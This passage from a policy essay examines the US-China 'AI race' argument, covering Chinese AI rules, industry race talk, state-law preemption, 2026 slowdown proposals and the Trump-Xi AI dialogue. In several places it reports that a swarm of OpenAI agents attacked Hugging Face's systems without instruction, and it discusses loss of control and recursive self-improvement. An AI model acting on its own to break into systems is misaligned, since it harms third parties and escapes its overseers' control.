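Webster also described a large body of binding Chinese rules, based on a cybersecurity law in force since 2017 and laws on data security and personal information from 2021. Companies may not, for example, use a customer's personal data to charge that person more. Later rules cover deepfakes and, since ChatGPT's release, generative AI in general. People who publish AI-generated content must label it conspicuously, and platforms must keep the label attached as the content spreads and try to detect unlabelled material. In 2025 the authorities were running a campaign to enforce labelling.

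Because these rules apply to AI itself, they are better evidence against premise 4, that China would not restrain itself, than the antitrust fines the AI Now Institute cited in 2023. They also bear on premise 3. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all produced strong models under rules that had no US federal equivalent. Regulation may have slowed them, but it did not keep them from competing.

Webster's caveats limit what can be concluded from China's rules. Many of the rules exist to protect the Communist Party. For example, developers must keep their chatbots from discussing the 1989 crackdown or insulting Xi Jinping. A government that burdens companies to preserve its own power might not do so to protect the rest of the world. The rules also deal mostly with the uses of AI that Lichfield would leave to the states. Webster said that China was much more hands-off about the risks of the most advanced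 models, and that its regulations did not seriously address threats to human survival. Several people in Shanghai told him they expected the dangers to appear first in American models, because those were further ahead.

In its strongest form, premise 4 concerns those models, and waiting for the Americans to find the dangers is a weak safety policy. It leaves open what Beijing would do once it had a clear warning, which American conduct may affect. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That is one person's remark, but it is what the security dilemma would predict.

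### Who gains from race talk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and three co-authors have asked who benefits from the race argument as a whole, as Rotenberg and his co-authors did for one bill. Their forthcoming paper, described in Transformer, extends the AI Now Institute's work to the AI companies and traces the argument from 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

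The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts in the same period. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China lead in AI.

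Companies have used the same warning about China to support very different requests, just as Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about export controls. A government can't choose a policy based on fear of China alone, so each proposal needs its own evidence. There is weaker evidence that the warnings influenced government decisions. A company that won a contract after warning about China may have won it for other reasons, and the moratorium lost 99 to 1 despite the industry's support.

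A speaker's interest also doesn't refute any of the four premises. If a company would warn about China whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence for or against the danger, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Transformer's article concedes that some advocates are sincere. Abiri says the argument survives because it serves powerful interests, but also tests its assumptions directly, noting for instance that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

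A speaker's self-interest matters most when outsiders have to rely on that speaker for the facts. Anyone can compare published models to see whether a lead lasts, and technology executives have no special authority on Beijing's intentions. But developers know far better than legislators how long an audit would delay a release, so their claims about premise 3 need the closest checking.

The same scrutiny applies to critics of the race argument. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and supported two of the research groups that appear to have influenced Biden's export controls.

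### Do state laws cost the United States its lead?

There is a serious case that state AI laws could weaken US competitiveness. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, published the week of the Action Plan, argues that a few large states would in effect set the rules for the whole country. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois alone were considering more than 240 AI bills. A 2024 survey of state proposals found 57 different definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence". R Street's strongest support comes from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. When he signed the state's AI Act in 2024, he said it would "create a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to override it. He later endorsed the moratorium.

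Counting pending bills exaggerates the burden, though. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. The association also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions. R Street shows that conflicting laws cost money, but neither it nor the executive order gives an estimate of how long they would delay American developers, so R Street's claim about losing the race remains a guess.

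Conservatives disagreed among themselves about this. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2025) accepts that there is a race but thinks the country whose people use AI most will win it. Dorsey argues that China can order its people to adopt AI, whereas Americans have to trust it first. Only 39% of Americans saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of people in China. In one survey, 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more if laws governed it. On this view, premise 3 is backwards, and removing state protections without replacing them would slow the United States down.

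People often use products they say they distrust, so such surveys are weak evidence of how regulation would affect adoption. The Chinese figure also doesn't fit Dorsey's contrast well, because a government can force people to use a product but can't force them to think well of it. The figure fits the broader claim about trust better, because China already has many AI rules, though censorship of bad news might explain it equally well. Dorsey would accept overriding state laws once Congress had passed national standards, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act now attempts.

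## September to November 2026: calls for a slowdown and the Trump-Xi meetings

In 2025 technology companies did the most to promote the race argument. By September 2026 the heads of several of them wanted AI development to slow down, and President Trump was using the race argument against them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google backed a coordinated slowdown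 the same day. On 13 September Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and repeated that the United States had to outpace China. According to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), he told the United Nations later that month that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Parts of the industry had not changed their minds. In May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described industry allies criticising Senator Bernie Sanders for sharing a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. A group backed by technology figures was also paying influencers to portray China as a technological threat. Trump shared the industry's concern about China without needing to be prompted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he cancelled an executive order on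 AI hours before the signing because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead, then issued a slimmer version two weeks later.

Some critics responded to the slowdown's supporters by questioning their loyalties. Siegel's Tech Policy Press essay *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (2026) collects the accusations without judging whether they are true. The White House adviser David Sacks thought the absence of "doomer" groups in China showed that someone had manufactured the American campaign. This is poor evidence, because China restricts independent advocacy of every kind. Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleased only China. Siegel expects such accusations to continue until AI companies face more checks and balances.

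### Could the companies slow down alone?

Paul Barrett, who wrote a 2023 report on generative AI with Hendrix, distrusts the executives for a different reason. Four days after Amodei's essay, Tech Policy Press published *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, in which Barrett (2026) calls their warnings "a misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. He argues that by asking for national or global rules, which are hard to get, executives draw attention away from what their companies could do immediately. Barrett writes that if Amodei believes the industry must slow down, he should slow the pace at which Anthropic builds, tests and releases its own products. Barrett also wants Congress to act, because he doubts that the companies will. He says Trump's use of competition with China "makes no sense upon close scrutiny".

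In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on the same site a day later, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf is worried about the race between American companies, which beating China would not end.

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes widely read essays on AI risk, answered the general charge of insincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He points out that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is good evidence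 that the fear is real and wasn't invented for advertising. It is weaker evidence against Barrett's narrower complaint, since an executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still leave the burdensome precautions to somebody else.

Amodei's only commitment that did not depend on anyone else was to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic much like an employee's. He wanted other American companies to join in limiting the rate of progress, and governments to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. His case against slowing down alone resembles the race argument on a smaller scale, with rival companies in China's place. However, Congress can bind every American company at once, so none has to lose ground to another by obeying, but no legislature can bind both American and Chinese developers.

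### How much could the United States slow down?

Amodei also thinks China limits how far the United States can slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his view that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the safety risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Amodei accepts much of the race argument but not its conclusion, because he would use the lead to make time for safety.

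The lead may be short, as it was when DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors.

If American companies were three months ahead, and such a limit delayed them by two months without delaying Chinese companies, one delay would use up most of the lead and a second would put China in front. If the real numbers were anything like these, premise 3, that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, would be plausible for rules of this kind, though still implausible for a rule about deepfakes.

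The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed, and they might not. The analysis summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* argues that China's progress depends closely on American progress, so stricter American rules would slow both. That fits what Arbel and Tokson wrote about rivals learning from the leader's results and training on its outputs. A follower can stay three months behind at almost any speed, but it might not stay behind a leader that had slowed drastically. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that an American government that wants to pace AI must get serious about securing Chinese restraint.

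Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, and drones need minerals, components and trained crews as well as software. Bauschard asks which capability gap would let one side do something to the other that the other could not prevent. The question is fair, and a gap in benchmark scores does not answer it. Bauschard's other main criticism is that Amodei fears AI will escape human control everywhere except in China, where he assumes it will obey the state. This criticism is weaker, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei puts loss of control first among the dangers of a Chinese lead.

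Being too far ahead is also risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent.

### Harms that do not depend on China

The value of much AI regulation does not depend on whether the United States leads China. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes harms that American rules would reduce whatever China did from harms that call for an agreement with China. Nobody thinks the Clean Air Act should have waited for China to pass a similar law, because cleaner air benefits Americans. AI companies are also already liable for libel, fraud and trespass, and it would be odd to suspend that liability until Chinese companies faced it too. Sunstein would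 support a federal AI commission that built on these laws, provided it did not stifle desirable innovation or endanger American interests. For instance, a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it also delayed work on defending against them.

Climate change is Sunstein's harder case. American cuts in greenhouse gases cannot solve the problem, but each cut does some good, so an international agreement would add to domestic action, which need not wait for one. Loss of control over AI is probably similar. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and American rules could make another such attack less likely, but they could not stop a Chinese system from escaping.

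Misuse fits the distinction less neatly. Hendrix opened his panel at Johns Hopkins University on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, by reading out recent headlines, including reports that Iran had used Anthropic's AI to target American warships and that the Houthis had used it in trying to build ballistic missiles. American law can require Anthropic to block such users, but they could then turn to an open-weight model, which no company can switch off. Domestic rules would still delay such misuse if open-weight models were less capable, but the delay would shrink as the gap narrowed.

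In a comment on Sunstein's essay, a reader named Matt Reardon objected that few people still deny that some sensible AI rule exists. He said the dispute is now over rules strong enough to protect against human extinction, which would restrict the work that might give a country a decisive advantage. That is true of Amodei's proposals, but politicians who invoke China rarely say which rules they mean.

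Hendrix asked his panel what Congress should do about AI, setting China aside. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered first, on a panel with Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the retired Air Force officer Jack Shanahan. Duffy thought the United States would lead best by relying on its historical strengths, such as openness, due process, accountability and attracting talented people. Duffy also said Americans should know much more about who finances AI and where their taxes go. As an example of the dangers of haste, Duffy cited a data centre in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. Rules that would have made it safer already existed, Duffy said, but officials had cut the permitting process short. If Duffy is right, pressure to move fast can weaken protections even when no law is repealed.

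Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast discussion between Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright, took up the related worry that existential fears might be overshadowing immediate threats. On Sunstein's account, those immediate threats are also where the United States has the least reason to wait for China.

### Osaji's race for users

In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, published by Tech Policy Press a week before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, Osaji (2026) wrote that Beijing wanted as many people in as many countries as possible to use Chinese AI, so it favoured models that were cheap, open-weight and easy to export. According to Osaji, Beijing did not expect that the country with the most powerful model would necessarily win.

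Osaji attributes the low prices to three things. First, the central government has taken control of where data centres are built, after local governments raced to build unneeded ones. Second, it is connecting data centres in a national network so that companies can use idle capacity, and placing heavy workloads in western provinces with plentiful energy. Third, Chinese companies have adopted designs that save computing power, such as the mixture-of-experts architecture of DeepSeek's V3. The national network is compatible with Transformer's finding that Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, because renting out spare capacity to many companies differs from concentrating it on one giant model.

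Osaji puts the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $11.25, more than six times as much. The evidence on adoption is more mixed. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads, and by one estimate up to 80% of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models. That estimate leaves out everyone who uses closed models, and it comes from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that warned Californians in 2024 that a safety bill would help China.

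Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) also finds that Chinese developers compete on measures other than raw capability, partly because of the constraints they face. In the Hoover Institution interview *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics distinguishes three contests, for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. He and Elizabeth Economy also examine why China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many people assume.

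Osaji's essay is a good answer to the claim that both governments are racing to build artificial general intelligence. But it still describes a contest, and under one American definition of winning, it confirms premise 1, that the two countries want the same prize. Sacks had said that winning meant having most of the world run on American chips and software, and Osaji thinks Beijing wants nearly the same for Chinese chips and software.

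It is less clear what the winner of that contest would get. Osaji notes that open-weight models are hard to make money from. A user in Kenya or Brazil who has downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, owes Alibaba nothing and can replace it next year. China may gain goodwill, cloud customers and some influence over what chatbots say about Chinese history. Those are real advantages, but they hardly justify leaving American AI unregulated.

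### Liu and Widder on race talk

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder reject the question of who is winning. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, summarise their study *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* for Tech Policy Press. They compared how four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release, using American government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, the American forum Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The groups gave quite different accounts of the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used:

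| | Official texts | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A matter of Nvidia's share price (Reddit) |
| China | A blockade that failed (Xinhuanet) | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's CUDA software (Zhihu) |

A House committee accused Nvidia in a report of designing chips to get around the export controls. Xinhuanet wrote that DeepSeek had shown that such controls could not hold Chinese AI back. Some of the engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek pointed out that it still ran on an American company's software.

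The study follows three themes, each of which joins a physical thing to a political story: sovereignty (the chip), scale (the data centre) and openness (the file of model weights). Under each, Liu and Widder look for a loop in which talk of a race justifies spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that there is a race. For instance, when DeepSeek did well with the weaker chips that export controls allowed, American officials took this as a reason for more controls. Similarly, the belief that better AI needs ever more compute leads to spending on data centres, which people later cite as evidence for the belief. When R1 did well with much less compute than people had assumed necessary, American officials concluded that they needed to build faster.

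This kind of comparison can show that people drew opposite lessons from one chip, and that not everyone saw it as the national victory officials described. But forum users don't represent the public, and a committee report, a state news article and a Reddit thread have such different purposes that some contrast was inevitable. The four readings are also largely compatible, because controls can leak, fail to stop one good model and leave China dependent on American software at the same time.

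Liu and Widder go further when they write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Texts cannot settle whether Chinese models are three months or three years behind, or whether a lead would matter militarily. To show that the loop drives events, one would also need evidence that governments or companies would have spent less without the talk. Some of that money would have gone into data centres anyway, because customers were paying for AI. Where the loop does operate, the chips and data centres it produces are real, so each government has something to react to even if it began by reacting to a story. The loop does undermine the habit of citing American spending as evidence of Chinese intentions.

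### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington in late September. Before the visit, the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, had urged US and Chinese officials to talk seriously about the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced AI. The White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed these steps and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. By early October, Chorzempa and Economy were discussing what a new US-China dialogue on AI could achieve.

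Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen in the week of 16 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and to continue talking about AI. On 23 November, the Brookings event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covered how the two governments were moving forward with the formal dialogue and the emergency channel.

Neither a dialogue nor a hotline limits what anyone may build, so they fall well short of the Chinese restraint that AEI made a condition of slowing down. Beijing also gives up very little by accepting them, so they are weak evidence against premise 4, that China would not restrain itself. But a hotline could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might well mistake it for an attack by the United States, and Washington would need a quick way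 to tell them otherwise.
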